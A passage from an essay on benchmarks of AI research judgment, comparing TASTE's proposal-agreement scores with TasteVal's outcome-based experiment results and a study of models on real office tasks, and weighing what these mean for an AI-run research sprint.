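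The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other newer models scored near it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Models had therefore become much better at mathematics without a corresponding improvement on this test.

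The test is small, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for each model, so it can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal fitted the question. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used little computation and had no web search. Another commenter wanted to see whether models would improve if they debated the proposals, as the researchers had.

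A larger problem is that the test measures agreement with people instead of whether the research would have worked. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. An AI with much better judgment would sometimes disagree with them for good reasons, and TASTE would mark those choices wrong, so the test could never show that an AI had surpassed the researchers. Low scores from current models probably do reflect weak judgment, since their choices are close to random.

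TasteVal, which scores results, suggests the opposite. Sherburn gave 20 models eight open-ended problems typical of leading AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent carried out the experiments for all of them, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100. At least two human experts tried each problem, and the best of their attempts set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 surpassed that standard, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

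In a sprint, a multiplier of 2.3 would help about as much as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments (0.36 OOMs). According to *TastyBench*, *AI 2027* gave skill at choosing experiments a central role because research would otherwise soon run into sharply diminishing returns from limited hardware and slow trials. TasteVal is evidence that AI can choose better than experts when someone else has set the problem and the results come back within hours.

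AI performs less well on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organization expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on its own index of capabilities. A single number for ability would therefore be misleading at the start of a sprint, because AI can produce a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years and still fall short at office work.

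The weakness that TASTE found could matter more in a sprint than these everyday failures. TasteVal gives each model its research problem, but an AI in charge of a sprint would have to decide which problems were worth pursuing. If it couldn't tell a promising proposal from a poor one, it would have to run the experiments to find out, which would use the compute it was trying to save.
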